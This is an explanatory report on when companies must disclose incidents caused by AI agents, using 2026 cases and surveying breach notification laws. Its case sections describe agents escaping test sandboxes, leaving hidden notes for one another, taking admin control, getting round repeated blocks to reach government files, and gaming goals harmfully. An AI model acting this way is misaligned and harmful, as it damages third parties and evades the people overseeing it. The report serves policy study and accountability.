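# Disclosure obligations for incidents caused by AI agents

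## What is an AI agent incident, and who knows about it first?

Disclosure obligations for AI agent incidents require a company to tell others when an AI agent it built or operates has done damage or entered a computer system without permission. Few of the rules now in force mention agents. Lawmakers wrote most of them to deal with stolen personal data, protect shareholders or regulate AI models in general. Merken and Scarcella (2026) reported in the Reuters article *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that the United States had no single federal law aimed at the companies that develop the most capable AI systems, and no broad duty to publish dangerous model behaviour before it causes concrete harm. The gap drew attention in the summer of 2026, when the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during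 tests.

### Agents, developers and deployers

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools, over many steps, with little human direction. If someone asks a chatbot how to keep a server running, it returns text, and a person decides what to do with the advice. An agent given the same request can log in, read the error messages, change the settings and check whether the change worked. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cyber security guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and partners in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, lists an agent's usual components: a large language model, outside tools and data, a memory, and a planning routine. Some agents also start other agents to handle parts of the job.

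An agent's mistakes are harder to reconstruct than a chatbot's because an agent works in many steps. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. They point out that a fault in an ordinary AI system may involve only one input and one output, while an agent's incident runs through a chain of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory accesses. An investigator can learn little from the end state alone, such as a missing file or an odd login.

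Suppose a firm that runs appointment software for hair salons tells an agent to clean up duplicate entries in its customer database. The agent mistakes two salons with almost the same name for one business and deletes one of the entries, and that salon loses three years of client records. The company that trained the model behind the agent is the developer. The software firm, which put the agent to work, is the deployer. The salon is an affected third party, meaning a person or organisation whose systems or data the agent touched without permission. One company can be both developer and deployer, as when an AI company tests its own agent.

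The deletion is an AI agent incident, an event in which an agent's own actions caused, or could have caused, harm or unauthorised access. If the database had refused the command because the agent lacked the right to delete whole accounts, the event would have been a near miss, which could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, divide incidents in the same way and distinguish both kinds from hazards, which are weaknesses that exist before anything happens. An agent with needless power to delete accounts is a hazard from the day the firm switches it on. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared official definitions and found that they differ on whether near misses count as incidents.

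### Attack, failure and unrequested harm

Sometimes an agent does harm because an attacker has exploited it. The Australian guidance describes an agent that approves purchases and has wide access to email, contracts and payment systems. A criminal compromises a minor tool in its workflow, then uses the agent's permissions to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look ordinary because every action came from a trusted account.

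An agent can also fail at its task without an attacker, as in the salon deletion. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions a real case in which an agent with remote access to a user's computer made system changes that left the machine unusable.

An agent can also achieve what its user wanted by taking a harmful step that nobody asked for. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) relayed a small example from ABC News, in which an assistant booking gym classes reserved them beyond the period the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. Engineers call this specification gaming, meaning that the agent meets its goal as literally stated but in a way that defeats the purpose. The agency illustrates it with an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and switches off security updates because they require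 a restart.

Failure and unrequested harm can be hard to tell apart. The salon agent may have deleted the records because it confused two names, which is a failure, or because a smaller database counted as a tidier one, which is gaming the instruction. The salon sees an empty client list either way, and someone would have to read the agent's logs to find out why the records were deleted.

From here on, this report mainly covers failures and unrequested harm. Attacks on agents still fit existing security reporting, which is designed for cases where a malicious outsider harms a system's operator. Pustozerova and colleagues want reports of such attacks to include details particular to agents, such as what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, but the roles stay the same. When the agent's own conduct is the problem, there may be no malicious outsider, and the harm may fall on someone other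 than the operator.

### When the reporting company is the source

In an ordinary data breach, the company that reports the incident is the victim of the break-in. It examines its own logs, works out what was taken and warns its customers, though it may never learn who the intruder was. It makes sense to give this company the duty to report because it holds most of the evidence.

An agent incident can reverse these positions, because the developer may be the source of the intrusion, hold the only full record of it, and be the only party able to say whose agent it was. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes such a case. In July 2026 the company searched 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which a model had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation.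 Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that ran the test environment, the models were wrongly told in the test instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Two of the three organisations had replied to Anthropic by the time it published its account, and neither had noticed the intrusion. A duty on the victim to report would therefore have produced no report from either of them.

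A victim may detect an attack by an AI agent without learning whose agent it was. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described in detail an attack on the company's model-sharing platform, drawing on more than 17,000 logged events, but could not name the model behind it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) identified its own models as the source.

The developer's advantage comes from the records it keeps. Ezell and colleagues sort the evidence that explains an agent incident into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools the agent used. The logs can include the model's chain of thought, which is the text it generates to work through a problem before acting. Public incident databases rarely contain any of this, because they depend on voluntary submissions and the material is sensitive.

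One of Anthropic's three incidents shows how much a model's chain of thought can add to the victim's logs. A model uploaded a booby-trapped software package to PyPI, the public registry for Python code. Early in its chain of thought, the model had noted that this would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because it did not recognise the genuine certificates that secured its connections. The package stole credentials from a security company whose scanner installed it. The company's own logs could have shown the theft, but not that it was carried out by a model that believed it was in an exercise.

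A developer can often know about an incident first because it holds the records, but sometimes nobody has read them. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, but the company found them on 24 July, after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. In the Hugging Face case, iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI noticed the attack only well after the victim had contained it.

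The developer does not always have the record. If a deployer runs a model on its own computers, the logs stay there. Sidhu and colleagues stress that signs of an incident may be scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and the businesses that build products on a model, and that none of them sees everything. They cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. In the salon case, the owner would probably be the first to know, on opening the appointment book. The reversal is strongest where the developer runs the agent itself and the agent strays into a third party's systems, as in the 2026 tests, and weaker where a customer deploys the agent and the damage is easy to see.

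### What disclosure is for

Disclosure can let victims protect themselves, help emergency responders contain the damage, teach other companies what went wrong, hold the responsible company to account, and tell investors and voters what they need to know to judge it. These purposes call for different recipients and deadlines, and Anthropic's booby-trapped package can illustrate all five purposes.

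The package stayed on the registry for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The owners of those systems needed a warning within hours, if possible, with just enough detail to know which passwords and keys to replace. An explanation of the model's reasoning would not have helped them at that point. The registry's automated defences had already removed the package, but its staff needed the package's technical traces to check for related uploads.

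Other AI companies could wait a few weeks to learn that a test environment two firms believed was sealed had an open path to the internet, and they didn't need the victims' names. A regulator or court that wants to assign responsibility needs far more, including the full transcripts, and can take months to review them. Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's conduct doesn't match its developer's intentions. That may well be right, but Anthropic was judging itself, and outsiders need the evidence to test its conclusion. Investors want to know whether the event will cost the company money, and voters want to know whether such companies have their agents under control; neither group needs the attack code.

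Anthropic notified its contractor and began contacting the three organisations on 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents, and published its account on 30 July. It also gave the registry the technical traces, urged other AI companies to search their own records, and began talks with METR, an independent evaluator, about a review with access to all the transcripts. It did not say who ran the other 14 systems that had installed the package, or whether anyone had warned those operators.

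Some of these purposes conflict. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals, and concluded that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability. People hold back from voluntarily reporting mistakes if the recipient can fine them. The usual remedy is to run separate systems. The US aviation regulator has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of staff, from pilots to airport employees.

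*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, draws a related distinction between three activities. Information sharing is continuous and goes in every direction; incident reporting follows a defined event and usually goes from a company to an authority; incident response happens in real time and aims at containment. The brief would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing. That preference deserves some caution, because the Forum is an industry body whose members, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are the companies that would have to report. The distinction is still useful, because a report that reaches a regulator after two weeks comes too late to help a company whose passwords are compromised today.

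American law already sets different disclosure duties for different audiences. According to Merken and Scarcella, listed companies must tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. All 50 states require notice to individuals when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. But a company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may not have to disclose it publicly if there was no data breach, no effect on investors, no harm to consumers and no rule for its industry.

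### The parts of a disclosure duty

Whatever its purpose, a disclosure duty has to specify seven things. Wei and Heim's framework for reporting systems covers several of them, including who reports to whom, whether the law requires a report, and who may learn the reporter's identity. A statute also has to set deadlines and say what a report must contain, but the framework has no separate entry for either.

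| Part of the duty | What the rule must settle | In the salon example |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developer, deployer or both | The software firm can confirm the deletion; the model's developer may be better able to explain it |
| Trigger | Which events count | Does a deletion count if the firm can restore the records from a backup? |
| Start of the clock | The moment from which the deadline runs | The deletion, the firm's discovery of it, or the salon's complaint |
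| Recipient | Who gets the report | The salon, a regulator, the developer, the public |
| Content | What the report has to say | A short warning, or the agent's full log |
| Confidentiality | Who else may see it | Whether the salon's name and the log stay private |
| Penalty | What follows if the company stays silent or lies | A fine, a lawsuit, or nothing |

A disclosure deadline means little until the rule defines when it starts, and for agent incidents the start date may be recorded in the developer's own files. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* dates the company's notice to 10 September. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 21 June if it ran from the access. If it ran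 from discovery, the agency would have to rely on OpenAI for the start date.

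## How were the agent incidents of 2026 disclosed?

OpenAI had records of the Medicare access for about four weeks before it told the Australian agency that runs the portal. Nobody else knew about the access, so nobody could press OpenAI to report it sooner. Other AI companies were in the same position in 2026. It remains unclear whether any law required them to report what their agents had done, so in practice each company decided when to disclose, whom to tell and how much to say.

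Two cases, both caused by OpenAI's agents, left enough dated records to follow almost day by day. OpenAI publicly disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face one day after linking the attack to its agents, but it took 29 days to report the Medicare access. It sent that report by email to an inbox for tips from the public.

### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep an agent's actions away from the outside world. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, which OpenAI published on 26 August, describes how the isolation failed. Agents that should have been working alone began leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages, and some used the store to reach the internet. An internal team saw signs of both in late May.

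The next warning came on 27 June. According to OpenAI's technical report, also published on 26 August, a monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and saw that the agents were using the software store to post messages to one another. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

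On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the store offline. Responders then found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the store, so they took it down and revoked the agents' credentials. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board, even though responders had identified it eight days earlier. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

On 6 July, a day after shutting the store down, OpenAI told one outside company, JFrog, about the flaw in JFrog's software that the agents had used. Security teams routinely handle such flaws through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's owner first and publishes later. OpenAI had no comparable routine for telling outsiders that its agents had organised themselves to get round the limits of a test, and its own chronology contains no record of it telling anyone at this stage.

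The date on which OpenAI "knew" therefore depends on which facts trigger the duty to disclose. By 27 June it knew that agents in a hacking test were misusing its network. By 5 July it knew that they had taken over part of its infrastructure, but it did not learn until 20 July that they had probably attacked another company. A duty that covered events inside a developer's own network could have produced a report before the Hugging Face break-in. That report might not have helped, since OpenAI's own responders had looked at the June evidence and let the test continue.

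### From the break-in to the full report

The agents regained internet access on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 servers there, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for internal services. Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, examined the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimated that roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 joined the attack. They counted more than 70,000 messages and files.

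Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and published a notice on 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended. It advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts, and said it had gone to law enforcement. It was still checking whether the intruder had reached any customer or partner data, and promised to directly contact anyone affected.

OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, and the notice worried it. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had accessed its data. Two days later, a separate alert led OpenAI's security team to agents that were attacking the company's own research network. The team found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have them replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Its evidence also contained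 the name of an OpenAI server and the outside storage account the agents had used, so the two companies had been investigating the same incident.

OpenAI announced its role the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the event "a significant security incident" in a social media post quoted in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). The announcement was quick for a company with two days of evidence, and it answered the question that Hugging Face had been unable to answer.

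The announcement of 21 July also gave few details. OpenAI named one of the models, said it had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and called its findings preliminary. It did not say how many agents were involved or mention the message board, the observation in May, the June alert or the takeover of the software store. It wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but a reader could not have known from this that staff had seen related behaviour for weeks and had allowed the test to continue.

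Some of these gaps may reflect what the authors knew at the time. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were pressing OpenAI for details. It also reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions about the incident, and that the company had promised a technical report without giving a date.

On 28 July, Hugging Face published a postmortem with contributions from OpenAI, which ran to 23 printed pages (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also updated its own announcement, disclosing that the agents had used four accounts on four other online services during the attack, and a few more accounts in other tests. OpenAI committed to notifying the owners of the services, which is not quite the same as notifying the account holders. It also clarified that the model it had first called "pre-release" was an internal prototype that it had never meant to release.

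The full technical report followed on 26 August, 36 days after the first announcement. It revealed the warnings in May, June and early July. It also revealed that on 26 May agents had used Hugging Face users' exposed credentials to create a repository on the platform, which OpenAI regards as a separate episode. OpenAI called the whole affair a "warning shot" and conceded that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. Under its new internal rules for severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

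OpenAI also reported the attack to the European Union's AI Office. The office found the report insufficient, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank.

This sequence of a brief notice, an update and a long report resembles the staged reporting that regulators use in other fields. It worked reasonably well for Hugging Face, the victim, because the company was talking to OpenAI directly from 20 July and did not depend on the public disclosures. Outsiders who wanted to judge OpenAI's conduct had to wait five weeks for OpenAI itself to provide the most important facts.

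### The Medicare statistics portal

The Australian incident happened earlier, came to light later and seems to have done much less damage. OpenAI had set an internal model to research public spending on medicines. The agent failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body, then turned to a Medicare statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia. Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, said at a press conference that the agent was repeatedly blocked, found a way around the blocks, read public and non-public files and wrote files to the server. He said he knew of no evidence that it had reached anyone's personal information.

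The best record of what followed is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November, at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) is a timeline drawn from them, and it puts the access at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. Albanese gave the date as 18 June, presumably because it was still 18 June in the United States.

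OpenAI's security team had documented the access by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The team found the case while reviewing billions of past training and test runs, a search prompted by the Hugging Face attack. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate had published a notice about that attack as a lesson in what AI agents could now do. The directorate did not know at the time that an OpenAI agent had been inside an Australian government server five weeks earlier.

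Services Australia received OpenAI's notice at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. OpenAI wrote that one of its models had used a "security vulnerability" to read parts of internal program files, list other files and create a small test file. It said it had found no evidence that the model took personal information or credentials, or kept access, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, adds that the email was five paragraphs long.

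In its email, OpenAI admitted what its model had done, identified the affected page and offered proof. But the email was written much like a bug report and sent to the inbox for bug reports, and Services Australia treated it as one. Staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began testing whether the flaw was real on Monday 14 September and confirmed it the next day. The agency alerted the Australian Signals Directorate only after that. According to the Guardian, it did not ask OpenAI for further details until 22 September.

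The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Albanese made it public on 24 September, Australian time, two weeks after the email, so Australia was responsible for part of the delay. During those two weeks, government staff worried in their messages that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. Albanese said the government had needed to establish the facts. OpenAI later gave much the same reason for its own delay.

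The acting prime minister, Richard Marles, met Altman earlier in September and later recalled that Altman had not mentioned the breach. Altman may not have known about it, which would mean that news of an intrusion into a foreign government's server had still not reached the chief executive weeks after his security team wrote it up.

Albanese told Altman that he objected to both the delay and the public mailbox. He set up a taskforce, referred the case to a parliamentary committee and asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that the agent had potentially compromised three government systems besides the portal.

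### OpenAI's apology

Early on, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had notified the organisations and was giving them technical information, according to *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026). OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), writing, "We are sorry and working to do better in the future." It admitted that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation and that it should have handled its response better.

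OpenAI said it had planned to give the agencies a detailed account after finishing its investigation, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It attributed the breach to an internal model that lacked the safeguards on its public products, Xinhua reported in *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). Albanese responded that OpenAI had been very constructive and open since the breach became public. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, then apologised in person to a parliamentary committee, White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

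I would not dismiss the explanation, because an incomplete notice can mislead and may need correcting. But in July OpenAI had published preliminary findings after a single day. The obvious difference between the cases is that Hugging Face had already detected its intruder and disclosed this publicly, while Services Australia had not noticed anything.

### The wiki, Gemini, Meta and Anthropic cases

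Two other incidents became public because reporters found them. OpenAI's agents had edited a public wiki, and the company did not discuss what it called the "wiki incident" until Reuters had published a story about it. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that OpenAI did not immediately answer questions about what it had known or why it had waited. In a statement on X, OpenAI said it needed to expand its disclosure practices and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment that appears during training, evaluation or deployment.

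The point about standards is fair, and the contrast with JFrog supports it, because a routine existed in that case and OpenAI followed it within a day. But a company doesn't need an industry standard to tell a website's owner that its agents have been changing the pages.

The other case involved Google's Gemini model. Fischer and Presta write that it hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Google may have told the three companies much sooner.

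Meta disclosed its case voluntarily in early August. A model it was developing had hacked a third party's system after an independent testing company set up the test incorrectly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Anthropic's three intrusions also happened in an environment run by a contractor. Because an outside firm was involved in all these cases, a rule that requires only developers to disclose incidents would depend on that firm to tell the developer what it saw.

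Anthropic's disclosure is the best evidence that a company will sometimes disclose incidents voluntarily. The victims it had heard from hadn't noticed the intrusions, so it could probably have kept quiet, but it went public within a week of finding them. However, Anthropic had searched its records only because of OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI also began searching its own old runs, where it found the Medicare access, after the Hugging Face attack. Much of what the public knows about the agent incidents of 2026 therefore traces back to Hugging Face detecting the attack on its systems.

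### How long each step took

Most of the delay came before the developer knew of the incident. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had a record of the access by day 54 of the 83 days between the access and the email. For Anthropic, about three months of the delay came before discovery and three days after. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery would not shorten the delay before discovery, and might even reward a company for not reading its logs.

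The time between discovering an incident and telling the affected party ranged from less than a day for Hugging Face to 29 days for Services Australia. The same company was responsible for both the shortest and longest delays, so corporate culture alone can't explain the difference. I suspect outside exposure mattered a good deal. The wiki and Gemini cases support this, though Anthropic's conduct is evidence against it. The Hugging Face attack was also much more serious than the Medicare access, and there are too few cases to separate the effects of severity and publicity.

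We cannot tell from these incidents how often companies stay silent, because the list includes only those that a company disclosed, a victim detected or a reporter heard about. Nobody outside the developers knows how many others there were. The cases also come from a few very large companies during months of unusual attention, and most occurred in training and testing. They offer little guidance on what an ordinary business would do after an agent it had bought damaged a customer's records.

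The table covers the four cases for which the accounts above give at least one interval. Intervals run from the event unless otherwise noted, and a dash marks an interval that the accounts do not give.

| Case | Developer aware | Affected party told | Government told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (from 11 July) | 9 days | Detected the attack itself; OpenAI made contact after 9 days | Hugging Face told law enforcement within 5 days | 5 days; OpenAI's role after 10 days |
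| Medicare portal (19 June) | 54 days at most | 83 days | Cyber agency after 88 days; Prime Minister's office after 92 | 97 days |
| Anthropic's three intrusions (from April) | About 3 months for the earliest | Contact began 3 days after discovery | — | 6 days after discovery |
| Gemini | — | — | — | Nearly 2 months |

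## What do breach notification laws require, and do they work?

OpenAI decided when to tell Services Australia about the Medicare access. A company that loses customers' personal data seldom has that freedom, because every US state and the European Union have laws on whom it must tell, many with a deadline. The oldest dates from 2002.

Breach notification laws are of two kinds. Personal-data laws protect the people whose records a company holds, and they apply when someone steals or exposes those records. Cyber-incident laws protect services that many people rely on, such as electricity and hospitals, and they can apply even if the intruder accesses no personal records.

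### Laws about personal data

In April 2002 an intruder broke into a California state data centre that held payroll records for about 265,000 state employees. The employees learned of it only weeks later. That year the legislature passed the first American data breach notification law, which took effect in July 2003.

The law soon had effects outside California. In 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint admitted that it had sold personal records to criminals posing as legitimate businesses. It first wrote to about 35,000 Californians, the only people it had a legal duty to tell. Attorneys general in other states objected, and the company then wrote to roughly 110,000 people elsewhere. Other legislatures copied the California statute, and in 2018 Alabama became the last state to adopt a breach notification law.

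California's statute requires a business or agency that owns or licenses computerised personal information to give notice when an unauthorised person has acquired it, or probably has, in unencrypted form. The statute defines "personal information" narrowly, as a name combined with, for example, a social security number or medical details, or an account login with its password. A company that only stores the data for someone else must tell the owner immediately.

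For two decades, California's breach notification law set no deadline in days. Since 1 January 2026, a business has had 30 calendar days after discovering a breach, or being told of it, to notify the people affected. It can take longer if police request a delay or if it needs time to work out what the intruder took. If the breach affects more than 500 Californians, the business must also send the state's attorney general a sample of the notice within 15 days of notifying them. Colorado, Florida, New York and Washington also allow 30 days, while Texas and Delaware allow 60. Many other states require only notice without unreasonable delay. Florida can fine a late company up to $500,000, while New York can fine it up to $20 for each missing notice, with a cap of $250,000.

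The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is broader. It treats any information about an identifiable person as personal data, and its definition of a breach includes accidental loss and destruction as well as theft. The controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, is responsible for notification. A processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf, must alert the controller without undue delay.

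*EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*, an article by the security vendor Bright Defense, summarises the current rule in Article 33 of the GDPR. The controller must report a breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The report must describe the breach, its likely consequences and the remedy, with approximate numbers of people and records affected. If the controller doesn't yet know all this, it can send the information in stages. Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people affected, in plain language and without undue delay, if the risk to them is high.

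The deadline depends on when a controller becomes "aware", which European regulators' guidance defines as the point where it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. A controller can't gain time by failing to pass the news on internally. Twitter's Irish subsidiary reported a breach on 8 January 2019, one day after its data protection officer heard about it. Ireland's regulator still fined it €450,000, partly because staff at the American parent company had assessed the problem by 3 January and the subsidiary should have known by then.

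### Laws about cyber incidents

The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022), or NIS2, covers mostly medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, transport, health, digital infrastructure and public administration. They must report "significant" incidents. According to a summary by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, an incident is significant if it has caused or could cause severe operational disruption or financial loss, or damage to other people or organisations. This definition includes some incidents that ended without harm.

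NIS2 is the clearest example of staged reporting in current law. An organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident, indicating whether it suspects "unlawful or malicious acts" and whether the incident could affect other countries (text reproduced by Springlex, 2022). Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it must send a fuller notification with a first assessment of severity and any technical traces of the intruder. The final report is due within a month of that notification. If the incident is still going on then, the organisation sends a progress report instead, and the final report is due a month after it has dealt with the incident. The authority should reply to the early warning within 24 hours where possible, according to the version published by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

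The American counterpart has taken much longer. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, after the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks showed how little the government learned from voluntary reports (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). The act needs a detailed rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which published a proposal in April 2024 and missed its legal deadline of October 2025. CISA sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026, where it was still under review on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

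Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Afterwards, covered companies in critical sectors will have to report a qualifying incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. Nobody outside the government knows exactly which companies and incidents the rule will cover. The law firm Wiley Rein says in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the final text is not public, and that companies had asked for changes to the scope, triggers and deadlines.

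China's deadlines are far shorter. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure there have had one hour to report a major cyber incident, and most other network operators have had four.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Start of the clock | Recipient and deadline | Content | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California breach statute | Owner or licensee of the data | Someone acquires unencrypted personal information without permission | Discovery, or notice from someone else | Affected people: 30 days. Attorney general: 15 days later, if over 500 people | What happened, which data, what the company is doing, what people can do | Damages to injured customers; state enforcement |
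| GDPR, Article 33 | Controller | Personal data breach, unless risk is unlikely | Awareness | Data protection authority: 72 hours where feasible | Nature and size of the breach, consequences, remedy | Up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| GDPR, Article 34 | Controller | High risk to people | Awareness | Affected people: without undue delay | Similar, in plain language | As for Article 33 |
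| NIS2 | Essential and important entities | Significant incident | Awareness | National response team or authority: 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month | Warning, first assessment, final account with cause | Maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2% of turnover for essential entities, €7 million or 1.4% for important ones |
| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Covered critical infrastructure companies | Substantial cyber incident; ransom payment | Reasonable belief; payment | CISA: 72 hours; 24 hours | Affected systems, methods used, impact | Subpoena, then court action; criminal liability for false statements |

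### One incident, several reports

A hospital in Europe that loses patient records in a cyber attack may owe reports under both the GDPR and NIS2, on different forms and to different authorities. American utilities have the same problem. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), a consultancy's account of a US Government Accountability Office panel, describes how one incident can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own definition and deadline. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has promised that the final CIRCIA rule will fit with existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

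Duplicate reporting takes staff time, and slides circulated in the Council of the EU warn that it may also discourage companies from reporting at all and lead them to work on reports when they should be containing the incident. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single reporting portal, run by ENISA, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. A company would file once, and the portal would pass the report to each authority that needed it.

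France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden resisted the single reporting portal, arguing that it would leave the differences between the laws in place, according to comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026). They preferred to make the reporting rules more alike. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the member states' joint position, agreed on 21 October 2026, replaces the single portal with one entry point per country and an EU-level information point.

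The same package would relax the GDPR's rule. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises the Commission's plan to extend the reporting deadline to 96 hours and focus on higher-risk breaches. A June draft of the member states' position, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), would require a report to the authority only if a breach was likely to create a high risk, the current threshold for telling the people affected. Controllers would still have to keep records of unreported breaches. The slide deck *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* lists Europe's data protection authorities as supporters of both changes. These authorities received more than 350 breach notifications a day in the year to January 2025, by the law firm DLA Piper's count, which gives them some reason to support the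 changes.

None of this is law yet. The October position keeps the 96 hours, but Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) stresses that the current obligations still apply. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations can start only after the Parliament settles its own position.

### What the notices achieve

The best-known test of breach laws uses the fact that American states adopted them in different years. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used consumers' identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. It compared the change in states that had adopted a law with the change in states that had not yet adopted one. This controls for lasting differences between states and for anything that affected the whole country in a given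 year. The paper estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 per cent on average.

That effect is modest and not especially firm. An earlier version of the paper, with data ending in 2006, found no statistically significant effect. Complaints are also an imperfect measure of theft, since many victims never complain. Some people may complain only because a notice alerted them, which would hide part of the laws' benefit.

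A notice law could reduce identity theft in two ways. People who receive a notice can protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit, and companies can spend more on security to avoid having to send one. Romanosky and his colleagues could not separate the two effects, but other researchers have studied each.

The evidence on security spending is not very encouraging. Murciano-Goroff (2019) tracked the web-server software of more than 200,000 American organisations and found that breach laws led them to keep it only slightly more up to date. Many breach laws exempt encrypted data, which gives companies a reason to buy encryption software. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, found no fall in publicised data losses among American hospitals that used such software. Losses from internal fraud and missing equipment rose. Encryption may have made staff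 less careful, or hospitals with bigger problems may have been keener to buy it.

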